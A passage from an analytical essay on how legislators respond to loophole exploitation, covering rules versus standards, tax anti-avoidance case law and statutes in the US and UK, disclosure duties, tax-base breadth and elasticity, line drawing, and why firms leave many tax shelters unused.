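A cycle of rule and workaround that has ended can also start again when circumstances change. The caps on savings interest did depositors little harm while market rates stayed near the caps, but became expensive for them when market rates rose. A rule change that makes every variant of a workaround unprofitable at an interest rate of 1 percent may fail to do so at 5 percent. New technology can also make a variant profitable by making it cheaper to build. Ohio's 2018 law is better protected than most against such changes because it also made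 the licensed loan worth offering.

These few chains cannot show how often patching works, because a rule that worked after one amendment attracts little attention. Experiments with AI systems, described in a later section, can repeat the patching under controlled conditions. For human cases, it helps to measure the harm after each round instead of counting new variants. By that measure, China's 2021 ban on families of synthetic cannabinoids may have largely succeeded, even though chemists are still inventing substitutes.

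## Rules, standards and general anti-avoidance law

When a legislature patches a rule, it again decides in advance which acts the rule covers, and people can keep looking for an act it failed to describe. The legislature can instead leave part of that decision until after people have acted. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a bright-line rule, because the legislature fixes its content before anyone drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a judge or official decides afterwards what was reasonable. Someone who drives at 29 miles an hour on black ice obeys the speed limit but may well break the standard.

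### What each one costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow, is the best-known analysis of this choice. A rule takes more work to write, because officials have to study the conduct and settle its treatment before any case arises. A standard takes more work to apply, because everyone who wants to comply has to predict what a court would decide, and each court then has to decide it. A rule therefore saves work overall when the same conduct comes up thousands of times, but much of the work of writing it is wasted when the conduct is rare or its forms differ a good deal.

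Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $100 per case in legal advice and enforcement, while a standard for the same conduct costs $100,000 to write and $1,000 per case.

| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,010,000 | $200,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,100,000 | $1,100,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,000,000 | $10,100,000 |

The rule is cheaper than the standard when there are more than 1,000 cases. If the conduct takes ten forms, and each needs its own million-dollar rule while one standard covers them all, the rules are cheaper only when there are more than 11,000 cases.

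These figures leave out loopholes. Suppose that in one case in twenty somebody finds a legal substitute for what the rule bans, and that each substitute costs the public $10,000. That adds an average of $500 a case to the cost of the single rule, which is now cheaper only above 2,250 cases. If people find a substitute in one case in ten, the added $1,000 is more than the $900 that the rule saves on each case, so the standard is cheaper however many cases there are. (This assumes that the standard stops every substitute, which is generous.)

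### Gregory and the Duke of Westminster

American and British judges faced this choice in tax cases at almost the same time, and they chose differently.

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of a company that held shares in a second company. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on their value as a dividend. So she set up a third company and had the first one transfer the shares to it. Three days later she dissolved the new company, received the shares and sold them. Shareholders owed no tax on a "reorganization", which the tax code defined as a transfer of assets to a corporation that the same owners controlled. Gregory's transfer met the definition, so she reported only a capital gain, which was taxed less than a dividend.

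According to Desloge (2020), in *Clarity or Confusion?*, Gregory admitted that she had done this to save tax, and the Board of Tax Appeals accepted the transaction on a strict reading of the code. The appeals court reversed in 1934. Judge Learned Hand agreed that a wish to avoid tax does not by itself disqualify anyone from an exemption. But he took "reorganization" to mean a change made for reasons connected with running the business, and Gregory's new company conducted no business. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1935 and called the transaction "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization".

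The Duke of Westminster won his tax case. British law did not let him deduct his household servants' wages from his taxable income, but it did let him deduct annual payments promised by deed. He therefore signed deeds promising his gardener and other staff a weekly sum for seven years. His solicitors wrote to the staff that he expected them to accept this sum, plus enough to bring it up to their usual wages, and they kept working for about the same pay.

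The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the arrangement by four votes to one in a decision usually cited by its 1936 report. The majority held that the payments were not wages, because the Duke would owe them even if a servant stopped working for him. Lord Tomlin said that "every man is entitled if he can to order his affairs" so as to owe less tax, and he refused to look past the arrangement's legal form to its substance.

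The two decisions conflict less than their reasoning suggests, because the facts were different. Gregory's company existed for a few days and did nothing, whereas the Duke's deeds created debts that his servants could have enforced. A judge who cared about substance might have decided each case as the courts did, although the Duke's letter makes his case look weak.

British courts later moved towards Hand's position. In *Ramsay* (1981), a company with a real capital gain had bought a ready-made scheme whose steps produced a loss for tax purposes and a matching gain that was exempt. The Lords treated the steps as a single transaction, which produced neither a loss nor a gain. In *Furniss v Dawson* (1984) they extended this approach to a genuine sale with an extra step inserted to postpone the tax. *Barclays Mercantile* (2004), which the taxpayer won, restated the approach as ordinary interpretation,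 in which a court works out what the statute is meant to cover and then asks whether the transaction, viewed realistically, fits. In *UBS* (2016), a bank had paid bonuses in shares and attached a condition to the shares solely to qualify for an exemption. The Supreme Court ignored the condition. The courts have never overruled the Duke's case, but few advisers would now rely on it to defend a scheme like Gregory's.

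### Simple rules with a standard behind them

A legislature could respond to schemes like Gregory's by writing more detailed rules, but David Weisbach explains in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) why each new rule tends to create a need for another. Normally a legislature can let a rule mistreat a rare transaction, because few cases will arise. In taxation, however, a mistake in the taxpayer's favour makes the transaction common, because taxpayers seek it out. The legislature then has to write a provision for it, which will have mistakes of its own. Weisbach argues that an anti-abuse standard prevents this by stopping taxpayers from profiting from the mistake, so the transaction stays rare and the rule can stay simple.

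*The Common Knowledge of Tax Abuse* (Gergen, 2001) gives an example from the taxation of American partnerships. When assets leave a partnership, it should adjust the tax value of the remaining assets so that partners cannot deduct the same loss twice. But the adjustment requires valuing the assets, which can be costly, so the law lets partnerships skip it. The resulting errors do little harm as long as they are accidental.

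In *ACM Partnership*, a 1998 case involving the consumer-goods company Colgate, the participants had formed a partnership with little economic substance, intending from the start to create an artificial loss. Congress could have prevented this by making the adjustment compulsory, but every partnership would then have had to pay for valuations. Treasury regulations instead let partners skip the adjustment if the choice arises in the ordinary course of business, but deny the tax benefit to those who set out to exploit the option.

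The standard does not stop everyone from looking for loopholes. Officials presume that two transfers between a partnership and a partner are not a disguised sale if they are more than two years apart. Gergen points out that a determined seller will put up with the cost and inconvenience of keeping property in a partnership for two years. In the choice model, this burden is a redesign cost. The two-year line is also a bright-line rule that officials have added to a standard, so it brings back some of the behaviour the standard was meant to stop.

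### Certainty, power and trust

Critics complain that nobody can tell in advance what a standard forbids. The legal scholar Joseph Isenbergh called decisions like *Gregory* an "essentially aesthetic response" to taxpayers whom judges thought unworthy, and a dissenting judge in *ACM* accused his colleagues of applying a "smell test". Gergen, who quotes both, defends the standards but concedes that they do not account for the results courts reach under them. Many people do things that make little sense apart from their tax benefits, such as giving a charity shares that have risen in value when it would prefer cash, and no tax lawyer considers this abusive.

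Some cases are unclear. American law allows two corporations to merge tax-free, but not a corporation and a limited liability company. The owners of the limited liability company can convert it into a corporation first. Gergen expects most tax lawyers to approve of this, though cautious ones would advise running the company as a corporation for a while before the merger, and nobody knows how long they would need to wait.

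A test of motive can also make the tax depend on when the taxpayer gets legal advice. In *Court Holding* (1945), a company had already negotiated the sale of a property when its advisers suggested giving it to the shareholders and letting them sell it. The courts treated this as a sham and taxed the company on the sale. If the owners had planned this from the start, the company would have owed no tax on the sale.

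Gergen replies that the results are not random, because good tax lawyers know when they are close to the limit of what the standard allows. That is less reassuring for people who can't afford such a lawyer. The lawyers' shared knowledge of what is normal gives the standard much of its content, so Gergen would direct it at novel plans with novel aims.

Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan argue in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991) that formal rules are less predictable than they look. They call exploiting loopholes "creative compliance", and its outcome is often hard to predict. Ohio's payday loan act of 2008 supports their argument, since two courts read it in opposite ways despite its formal definitions. McBarnet and Whelan also have doubts about standards, because businesses press for guidance on what a standard means, and that guidance becomes a new set of rules to work around.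 The two-year presumption for partnerships is an example of such guidance.

Another complaint is that standards favour the state. The government writes the tax code, and an anti-abuse standard lets it correct its own drafting at the taxpayer's expense. People who owe tax under a rule's wording but fall outside its purpose usually cannot use the standard to pay less. The dissenting judge in *ACM* thought that tax officials who disliked a transaction should go to Congress or issue a regulation.

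Gergen considers this argument generally frivolous, because the schemes tend to exploit technical details on which Congress has said little. He makes an exception where Congress has addressed the specific problem. For example, Congress limited the deduction of interest on loans tied to company-owned life insurance, and a company that stays within those limits has a good case for its deduction. The same exception should protect fund managers who hold their carried interest for the three years that Congress specified.

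He also argues that testing motive as well as substance restrains officials, because judges can then act only against people who set out to exploit a flaw. Another scholar, Alan Gunn, wanted courts to ignore motive and decide these cases on general principles of tax law, such as the principle that wages are taxed to the person who earns them. But tax law deliberately departs from principle in many places, and judges who followed Gunn's advice could remove any of these departures, even for taxpayers who had come across one by chance.

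The weakest point of an anti-abuse standard may be its reliance on the attitude of the people it governs. Weisbach's economic defence of the standard values coherent law only for its effects. Gergen finds a "deep irony" in this, because the standard works only if tax professionals believe that the law has some integrity. An adviser who believes this can recognise an abusive plan and tell the client not to try it, but one who does not will treat the standard as just another uncertain penalty.

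### Economic substance in American law

American courts developed *Gregory* into the economic substance doctrine, which denies a tax benefit to a transaction that meets the wording of the tax code but does little apart from saving tax. In one case, a Mrs Goldstein, who had won the Irish Sweepstakes, tried to shelter the money by borrowing at 4 percent and investing at 1 or 1.5 percent. This made sense only because she expected to deduct the interest. She lost the deduction even though the contracts were real. Couples who would pay less tax as single people have also lost after divorcing in December and remarrying in January. Gergen thinks a couple should win if they could persuade the court that they had divorced after a holiday quarrel and then reconciled, because the test is not meant to punish foolish decisions.

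By the 2000s the federal appeals courts disagreed about the test. Some required a transaction to have both a real economic effect and a purpose other than tax, some accepted either one, and others weighed all the factors together. In 2010 Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code and required both. The transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way", apart from federal income tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it other than those effects. A taxpayer whose transaction fails the test owes a penalty of 20 percent of the underpaid tax, or 40 percent if the relevant facts were not disclosed, and good faith is not a defence.

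The statute applies only to transactions to which the doctrine "is relevant", and Congress left the courts to decide which those are. Desloge argues that the law therefore added to the confusion it was supposed to end. In *Liberty Global* (2023), a federal court in Colorado held that the doctrine is relevant to any transaction that fails the two-part test, so relevance is not a separate requirement. Read literally, that could deny the tax benefits of ordinary choices that people make for tax reasons alone, including the charitable gift of shares. The court in *Summa Holdings*, the retirement-account case, had earlier worried about the doctrine's limits, because Congress had created the export companies in that case specifically to reduce tax.

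### Britain's general anti-abuse rule

Britain's 2013 anti-avoidance law is a standard by the definitions used here, although it is called a rule. It applies to abusive arrangements that had getting a tax advantage as a main purpose. An arrangement is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", given the purpose of the tax provisions and any intention to exploit their shortcomings.

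Under what lawyers call the double reasonableness test, the judge asks whether anyone could reasonably think the arrangement was reasonable, not whether it was. This leaves a wide margin for respectable disagreement. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), has to prove its case. It must also seek an opinion from a panel of outside experts, and the courts have to take that opinion into account. In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel rejected a scheme that rewarded employees in gold bullion. Since 2016 HMRC has been able to add a penalty of 60 percent of the tax that the taxpayer tried to avoid.

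These safeguards partly address the complaint about state power, but they also limit what the law can do. It probably could not be used against an arrangement that half the tax profession would defend, even if Parliament would have disliked the result.

### Duties to disclose

A standard is of little use against a scheme that officials don't know about. Since 2004, promoters of tax schemes in Britain have had to report them to HMRC if a tax advantage is one of the main benefits and the scheme matches one of a list of "hallmarks" (descriptions of typical features). The client must report the scheme if the promoter is abroad and does not report it, or is a lawyer bound by professional privilege. A business that designs its own scheme must report it.

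This gives the government an early chance to change the law, which shortens the lag that Kane saw as the regulators' great weakness. HMRC can also demand the disputed tax from users of a disclosed scheme at once, instead of waiting for a court to rule. American law similarly requires taxpayers to report any transaction that is the same as, or substantially similar to, one that the Internal Revenue Service has listed as avoidance, so a promoter cannot get around the requirement by changing a minor detail.

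The British hallmarks are rules, and promoters look for ways around them. Most schemes now on sale involve "disguised remuneration", in which a worker receives a small taxed salary and the rest of the pay as a supposed loan. According to HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025), a hallmark already covers these schemes, but promoters redesign them to try to avoid it or rely on tenuous arguments that it does not apply. The number of disclosures has fallen, which could mean that there are fewer schemes or that fewer promoters comply. By the end of 2024 HMRC had used powers introduced in 2021 to force 48 schemes onto the register.

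The government proposed a new hallmark for these schemes and a criminal offence of failing to disclose. The Finance Act 2026 then gave HMRC further powers against promoters. According to HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), it named 69 schemes and 68 promoters in the year to March 2026. It also issued eight notices ordering promoters to stop selling a scheme, down from 40 the year before. HMRC attributes most of the drop to having stopped arrangements earlier by other means.

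Many of these schemes are not legal substitutes. HMRC maintains that most do not reduce the tax owed, and the courts have agreed about disguised remuneration. The worker then owes the tax with interest, after paying the promoter's fee. Even so, about 36,000 people were using an avoidance scheme in 2022–23.

### Has avoidance fallen?

HMRC publishes a yearly estimate of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people should have paid and what they did pay, and attributes part of it to avoidance. *'Overly complicated' system leads to £35bn tax gap* (Royals, 2021) reports that this part fell from £4.7 billion in 2005–06 to £1.5 billion in 2019–20, based on the method HMRC used in 2021. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) puts it at £0.7 billion for 2023–24, or 1 percent of the tax gap.

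These figures can't be read as one continuous decline, because HMRC changed its method in between. In March 2025 HMRC estimated the loss from schemes marketed to individuals at about £0.5 billion, down from £1.5 billion in 2005–06. Three months later, after the latest revision of its method, it put the loss at about £0.2 billion. The revision probably explains much of that drop, since the market is unlikely to have shrunk by more than half in three months. HMRC had rated the uncertainty of its estimate for marketed schemes as "very high" in 2024.

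The total is unstable too. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) estimates the total tax gap at 6.4 percent of the tax due in 2024–25, or £59.2 billion, compared with 7.5 percent in 2005–06. But HMRC acknowledges in *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) that successive editions have raised the estimate for 2022–23 from 4.8 percent to 5.7 and then to 6.6. The increase is roughly £15 billion, about twenty times the 2025 estimate for avoidance. It also reflects changes to other parts of the gap, so it does not show that the avoidance figure is wrong by a similar factor. Ellen Milner of the Chartered Institute of Taxation, quoted in Tax Adviser's *Tax gap up* (2026), doubts how far HMRC can rely on such uncertain data to justify its decisions.

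A more basic limit is that the tax gap includes only tax that HMRC believes is legally due. Tax Journal (2013) noted that the avoidance estimate leaves out the intended use of tax reliefs and the shifting of profits abroad by some multinationals. A legal substitute that works, such as bricking up a tenth window to reduce window tax, lowers the tax due and so does not add to the gap.

The estimates are still some evidence that the trade in mass-marketed schemes has shrunk. They fit HMRC's count of only 20 to 30 active promoters and its report that large businesses and reputable advisers have mostly moved away from avoidance. The cause of the decline is much harder to identify, because the disclosure duty, the later court decisions, the 2013 law and the demands for early payment all affected the same taxpayers, and there is no similar unaffected group to compare them with.

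### Firms that buy enough substance

Two changes in European law do allow a comparison. Many countries have rules that tax resident parent companies on certain profits, such as interest and royalties, kept in subsidiaries in low-tax countries. In 2006 the European Court of Justice ruled in *Cadbury Schweppes* that, within the European Economic Area, governments may apply these rules only to "wholly artificial arrangements", such as letter-box companies. The eleven EU countries that had such rules therefore had to exempt subsidiaries with real economic activity.

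Gschossmann and Pfrang (2026), in *Do Substance Rules Have Substance?*, compared multinationals based in those countries with multinationals based in EU countries that had no such rules, from 2002 to 2009. After the ruling, the affected groups set up a 28 percent larger share of their new subsidiaries in low-tax countries. The share in high-tax countries did not change. The new subsidiaries had more staff and investment in their first three years than those of the comparison group, which suggests that their owners meant them to qualify for the exemption.

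This does not prove that a standard works worse than a rule, because one would expect firms to open more subsidiaries of the kind from which the ruling removed a tax.

The second change shows more about how firms satisfy a substance test. A 2016 directive required the other EU countries to adopt these rules, with an exemption for real activity, which it described loosely in terms of staff, equipment, assets and premises. Gschossmann and Pfrang compared low-tax subsidiaries that the rules newly affected with subsidiaries already subject to them, from 2012 to 2019. Staff costs in the newly affected subsidiaries rose substantially, but the number of employees rose only a little, and not in every version of the analysis. Fixed assets did not change significantly. The subsidiaries that responded were those with the most to gain, because they had a larger difference in tax rates, more of the targeted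 income or less activity to begin with.

Meanwhile, staff numbers and staff costs fell in the same groups' subsidiaries in high-tax countries. Gschossmann and Pfrang conclude that the groups moved activity instead of expanding, and in some cases may only have reported it differently. A firm that needs to show substance will tend to move people first, because they are easier to move than factories.

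Moving some of the work to the low-tax country partly meets governments' aim if they wanted profits taxed where people do the work, but if they wanted to stop groups from shifting profits there, the exemption lets a firm keep the tax saving by paying some salaries. A stricter court could ask whether the staff really run the business. The global minimum tax instead exempts an amount of profit equal to a set percentage of payroll and tangible assets. Officials can check that more easily, but a firm can also calculate exactly how much more profit it will shelter by adding an employee.

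## How broad a rule should be and where its boundary should fall

A legislature that has chosen between a rule and a standard still has to decide how much conduct to cover and where to draw the line. Economists have studied both questions for taxes, because they can measure how much people change their behaviour to pay less. They usually measure this with an elasticity, which here is the percentage by which reported income rises when the share of each extra dollar that people keep rises by one percent. If the elasticity is 0.5 and that share falls by 10 percent, people report about 5 percent less income.

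### Why the response is partly the government's choice

*Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity* (Kopczuk, 2025) revisits a model that Kopczuk and Joel Slemrod published in 2002, in which the elasticity depends partly on the government's choices and not only on how much people mind taxes. People who face a higher tax look for something untaxed to switch to, so their response depends on how many close substitutes the tax leaves out. In the simplest version, where nobody changes how much they work, the elasticity equals the share of spending that the tax does not cover. Broadening the tax from 60 to 90 percent of spending therefore lowers the elasticity from 0.4 to 0.1.

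Covering more things makes a tax more expensive to administer, so the government should stop broadening it when the next addition would cost more than it saves. A government that overlooks its ability to broaden the tax may see a large response to high rates and conclude that it should tax the rich less. That may be correct as long as the exemptions stay, but if the government removed them, it might do better to tax the rich more.

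Kopczuk (2004; final version 2005), in *Tax Bases, Tax Rates and the Elasticity of Reported Income*, tested the idea on American tax returns from 1979 to 1990. Two large reforms, in 1981 and 1986, changed tax rates and deductions together. He calculated the share of each taxpayer's income that escaped tax, mainly through deductions, and compared incomes three years apart. Since a change in income can also change a person's tax rate and deductions, he relied on the changes that each new law would have caused if the taxpayer's behaviour had stayed the same.

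Among married couples, the elasticity was 0.086 plus 0.942 times the deductible share of income. The 0.086 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so couples with nothing to deduct hardly responded to tax rates. After the 1986 reform removed several deductions, the average deductible share fell from 12 percent of income in 1985 to 7.3 percent in 1988, which lowered the elasticity from 0.199 to 0.155. The same formula gives 0.157 for couples with incomes below $30,000 and 0.285 for those above $100,000, because the richer couples could deduct a larger share of their income.

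The estimates for single people varied so much between samples that Kopczuk set them aside. When he compared only the years around one reform, none of the estimates was statistically significant. Individual tax returns also miss income that moves elsewhere. After 1986 the top personal rate was lower than the corporate rate, and many companies responded by having their profits taxed as their owners' personal income. Part of the rise in personal income was therefore matched by a fall in corporate income. Kopczuk now considers the neglect of such shifts the biggest weakness of empirical work in this field.

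### What a broader rule is worth

To decide whether broadening is worth its cost, a government needs to know how much value is lost to avoidance. *Tax Avoidance And The Deadweight Loss Of The Income Tax* (Feldstein, 1999) proposed calculating this from the elasticity of taxable income alone, because every way of reducing taxable income costs the taxpayer something. *The Taxable Income Elasticity and the Implications of Tax Evasion* (Bakija, 2011) explains the reasoning with a 30 percent tax. An employer can pay a worker an extra dollar in cash, of which she keeps 70 cents, or spend the dollar on an untaxed benefit. If the benefit is worth 75 cents to her, she prefers it, even though nobody gets the other 25 cents the employer spent.

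The first dollar that people shift in this way wastes almost nothing, and the last wastes almost as much as the tax it saves. The average waste per dollar is therefore about half the tax rate. If the tax rate is t and the elasticity is e, people shift roughly e × t ÷ (1 − t) of their reported income. Multiplying the two gives the usual approximation:

lost value = ½ × e × t² ÷ (1 − t) × the tax base

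Suppose the tax rate t is 40 percent, the base is 100 and the elasticity is 0.8. Then t² ÷ (1 − t) is 0.16 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.267, and the lost value is 10.7. A broader tax that halves the elasticity saves 5.3, so it is worth having if it costs less than that to administer. At a rate of 20 percent, the lost value would be only 2, and halving the elasticity would save 1. It is therefore worth spending more to cover substitutes when a rule takes more from people.

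Broadening usually also brings new income into the base. If it adds 25, the government can cut the rate to 32 percent and still collect 40, and the lower rate further reduces the lost value.

| | Tax rate | Base | Elasticity | Revenue | Lost value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tax | 40% | 100 | 0.8 | 40 | 10.7 |
| Elasticity halved | 40% | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 5.3 |
| Elasticity halved, larger base, lower rate | 32% | 125 | 0.4 | 40 | 3.8 |

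The formula overstates the loss when part of what people spend on escaping a tax goes to somebody else, as Raj Chetty points out in *Is the Taxable Income Elasticity Sufficient to Calculate Deadweight Loss?* A fine, for example, goes to the government. In a study of Russia's income tax that Bakija describes, the lost value was 13.1 percent of revenue if hiding income used up only real resources, such as time and convenience, but 3.9 percent if fines were the only cost.

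The formula also leaves out any good that an exemption may do. Abolishing the deduction for charitable gifts would probably lower the elasticity, but Congress wants people to make those gifts.

### Putting the line between poor substitutes

However broad a tax is, its coverage has to end somewhere. Weisbach (2000) observes in *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law* that treating everything alike would often be the cleanest solution, but that officials can usually only move the boundary between two categories, not abolish the categories.

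Weisbach (1999), in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, criticises the usual way of choosing that boundary. Officials ask what a "corporation" or a "debt" really is, list its typical features and classify each case by how many it has. Weisbach would instead tax each thing like its closest substitute, so that the things on either side of the line are poor substitutes for each other. A government that taxes butter should tax margarine too, even though they are different foods. He adds that a high rate can still be a mistake if people would readily give up the thing being taxed.

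His main example is the line between corporations and partnerships in American tax law. A corporation pays tax on its profits and its shareholders pay again on their dividends, while partners pay only once. Officials used to look for four corporate features, including central management and unlimited life, and treated a business with three of them as a corporation. Lawyers could remove a feature without changing much. For example, a business did not have unlimited life if a member's death would dissolve it, but the other members could agree to keep it going, so it could last indefinitely and still be taxed as a partnership.

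In 1996 the Treasury stopped using the four features to classify businesses. It now taxes a business as a corporation if investors can trade its shares on a public market or if it has incorporated under state law, and it lets most other businesses choose whether to be taxed as one. A business could give up unlimited life by changing a clause, but it cannot easily give up public trading if it needs to raise money from the public. This makes public trading a harder test to avoid, even though it is not what most people mean by a corporation, since many corporations have a single owner.

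Weisbach illustrates the choice with ten invented businesses, each of which would owe $100 if taxed as a corporation.

| | Public trading | Four features |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered if nobody rearranges | 6 | 10 |
| Businesses that rearrange to escape | 1 | 4 |
| Tax collected | $500 | $600 |

The four-feature test collects $100 more than the public-trading test, but would collect $500 more if no business rearranged its affairs to escape it. A business won't spend more to avoid a tax than the tax itself, so the extra $100 of revenue could cost businesses as much as $500 ($100 in tax and up to $400 spent on avoidance). Weisbach suggests using the ratio of the two revenue figures, in this case five to one, as a rough warning, because governments already estimate both when they change a tax.

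The ratio is only a warning because it leaves out what the businesses spend on avoidance. Suppose one business spends $99 to escape the public-trading test, while four businesses spend $20 each to escape the four-feature test. Avoidance then wastes $99 under the public-trading test but $80 under the four-feature test, which still collects more tax. Weisbach concludes that a line can be too hard to avoid, so counting the businesses that avoid it is not enough to judge it.

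A new line can also create loopholes elsewhere. By 1999 there were signs that the 1996 change was losing more revenue than the Treasury had expected. Companies were using foreign entities that counted as corporations under foreign law but as partnerships in the United States, and some used them to get round American rules for taxing foreign income. The companies were exploiting the right to choose that came with the new line, so whether the entities were publicly traded did not matter.

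### Banned lists, permitted lists and charges

A government can list what it forbids, list what it permits, or charge people for the harm they do. The table compares the three designs.

| Design | Nearest permitted variant | Innocent conduct lost | What officials must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned list | A close copy that no entry describes | Little, if the entries are narrow | Whether an act fits an entry |
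| Permitted list | The most harmful act that fits a permission | Harmless acts that nobody has approved | Whether an act stays within its permission |
| Charge on the harm | An act whose harm officials fail to measure | Useful acts, if the charge is too high | How much harm each act does |

In the earlier worked example, the firm earned 100 from the banned practice and could earn 87 from variant A, 76 from variant B or 60 from honest business. With a banned list, the legislature has to describe both variants and any profitable one that somebody later invents.

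Yudkowsky explains on his Arbital page why a list of banned things is hard to complete. "Poisonous" is one word, but an exact description of which molecules are poisonous would be extremely complicated. Someone planning a menu avoids the problem by choosing from foods already known to be safe. Yudkowsky similarly wants AI systems to choose among approved kinds of action, instead of being free to do anything not yet banned.

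A permitted list makes variants A and B illegal even if nobody has thought of them. But if someone invents a harmless variant worth 70, the firm must keep to the permitted practice worth 60 until an official approves the new one. Officials also spend time on each application, so licensing suits a few large activities better than millions of small ones. *Walking a Fine Line* (2014) lists licensing as one of four ways in which tax authorities draw lines, along with general rules, decisions in individual cases and private rulings for taxpayers who ask.

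The strict licence that Ohio created in 2008 did not stop payday lenders from making two-week loans, because an older licence still allowed these loans. Legislators who tighten one permission therefore have to check all the others. When Ohio narrowed the older licences in 2018, it also ruled out some loans that nobody had shown to be harmful.

The exemptions in Britain's 2016 drug law are in effect a permitted list too, and sellers of nitrous oxide tried to qualify for one of them.

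A charge on the harm does not require a list of either kind. Suppose the firm's old practice and variant A each do 50 of harm, variant B does 10, and honest business does none. If the government charges the firm for all the harm it does, the firm earns 50 from the old practice, 37 from A, 66 from B and 60 from honest business. It therefore chooses B, which is also the best result for everyone together, since B earns 6 more than honest business even after paying for its harm. A ban that covered B would lose that gain of 6.

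The charge works only if officials can measure the harm. Chicago's 2017 bag tax came closer to targeting the harm than the ban it replaced, since a store could no longer escape by ordering thicker bags. But it taxed each bag rather than the material in it, so shoppers paid the same tax on a heavy bag as on a light one. Under a fuel tax, the weight that Japan's carmakers added would have raised their customers' bills. A levy on each gram of sugar, unlike Britain's banded one, would have rewarded soft drink makers for every gram they removed.

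Some harms cannot be priced in advance. When a chip is sold, the US government cannot calculate how much damage a foreign army might do with it, and a payment would not undo the damage. It therefore requires licences for the most powerful chips.

### Naming the closest variant

Drafters can test a rule before it takes effect by naming the closest permitted variant of the practice it targets and asking whether that variant would be acceptable. Chicago's thicker bag and Ohio's relicensed two-week loan would have failed this test, while a British soft drink with slightly less sugar than the levy's threshold would have passed.

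"Closest" here means most similar in what the seller earns and what the customer gets, even though the wording may differ more. Someone who checked only whether the American chip rules allowed slightly slower chips would have missed the Chinese company that rents fast ones in Malaysia. Drafters may therefore do better to ask people in the trade what they would sell the day after the rule took effect.

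If the closest variant is unacceptable, the drafters can extend the rule to cover it and repeat the test. They can stop when the best remaining variant is either acceptable or less profitable than honest business. If each extension leaves another bad variant, or covers too many harmless acts, they should consider licensing the activity or charging for the harm.

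## Why many loopholes go unused

Chicago's grocers and Ohio's payday lenders took up a legal substitute once a new rule gave them a reason to. If every business did this, a profitable company with good lawyers would pay almost no tax, yet most such companies pay a good deal. Pollman points out that gaps and differences between laws are abundant, and asks "why don't we see more regulatory arbitrage?"

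### The undersheltering puzzle

Tax scholars call businesses' limited use of tax shelters the undersheltering puzzle. A tax shelter is an arrangement that produces deductions or losses to set against other income. David Weisbach helped to identify the puzzle. According to Chicago Booth's *Businesses, Want to Pay Less Tax?*, he wrote that with so many shelters available, it is not clear "why any business pays tax at all".

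The same article cites a count by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy that found at least 60 Fortune 500 companies, about one in eight, paid no US income tax in one year, on combined profits of $79 billion. But Dyreng and Hanlon (2019), in *Tax Avoidance and Multinational Firm Behavior*, review the research and conclude that multinationals pay a substantial amount of tax, although avoidance has grown over time. Few firms seem to incorporate in tax havens. Eric Allen and Susan Morse found that about 3 percent did, according to a summary by getAbstract.

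A company's tax rate is a poor guide to how many loopholes it uses. Andrew Belnap and two other accounting researchers compared 31 explanations for differences in tax, using more than 8,000 yearly records of listed American companies. Belnap says in McCombs School of Business' *What Makes Companies Dodge Taxes?* that many low rates come from "pretty benign factors". A company may pay little because it used a tax relief as Congress intended, or pay a lot despite using several shelters. Researchers have to ask companies which savings they passed up.

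### What tax executives say

In 2007, Graham, Hanlon and colleagues surveyed companies for *Incentives for Tax Planning and Avoidance* (2014). They invited 2,806 companies, and the final sample contained 595 American ones. The survey asked whether the company had ever considered and rejected a tax strategy proposed by an accounting, law, investment or consulting firm. Of the 509 companies that answered, 395 (78 percent) said they had.

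The most common reason these 395 firms gave for not using a tax strategy was that the transaction lacked a business purpose or economic substance, which 86 percent rated as important. Firms also cited possible harm to their reputation (70 percent), the risk that the tax authority would detect and challenge the strategy (62 percent) and bad press (58 percent). Listed companies were more likely than private ones to worry about their reputation (72 percent versus 59 percent).

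The 78 percent is the share of firms that had ever turned a proposal down, so a company that rejected one strategy and adopted ten counts the same as one that rejected all eleven. The leading reason for rejection, a lack of economic substance, also makes the refusals less puzzling. American courts could already strike down such transactions, so many of the rejected strategies may never have been legal substitutes.

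These answers also don't refute Yudkowsky's claim, because he limited it to people who expect no legal or social penalty, which excludes those who fear courts or newspapers. But the answers suggest that this exception covers a large part of corporate life, which makes his claim easier to defend but much less general.

Executives might give a flattering reason for a decision they made on other grounds, so Graham and colleagues compared the survey answers with company accounts. Firms that rated reputation as important paid higher cash tax rates over the long run and scored lower on a statistical measure of tax shelter use. These results give the answers some support, but the shelter measure is doubtful. It put the average listed company's chance of using a shelter at 94 percent, which would leave very little non-use to explain, and Graham and colleagues question how to interpret it.

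Studies of companies publicly caught using tax shelters seem to contradict the survey. *The Reputational Costs of Tax Avoidance* (Gallemore, Maydew and Thornock, 2014) examined 118 such firms and found no sign that they lost sales or replaced their chief executives more often. Nor did the firms avoid less tax afterwards, as Graham and colleagues report from an earlier version of the paper. But companies with a lot to lose from exposure may never buy a shelter, so the sample may consist of the firms for which reputation matters least. Fear of exposure could therefore be keeping many firms from using shelters, even if exposure does little harm to those that are caught.

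Some companies look restrained to outsiders but leave tax savings unused because they are pursuing another goal, such as higher reported profit. In 47 percent of the listed companies, the tax executive said that top management cared more about the tax rate in the published accounts than about the cash the company paid in tax. A scheme that only postpones tax saves cash now, but the accounts normally record the postponed tax as an expense straight away, so reported profit does not rise. An executive who is paid to raise reported profit therefore has little reason to use such a scheme.

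### What a workaround costs

Victor Fleischer's article in the Texas Law Review lists five constraints on regulatory arbitrage: law, transaction costs, professional standards, ethics and politics.

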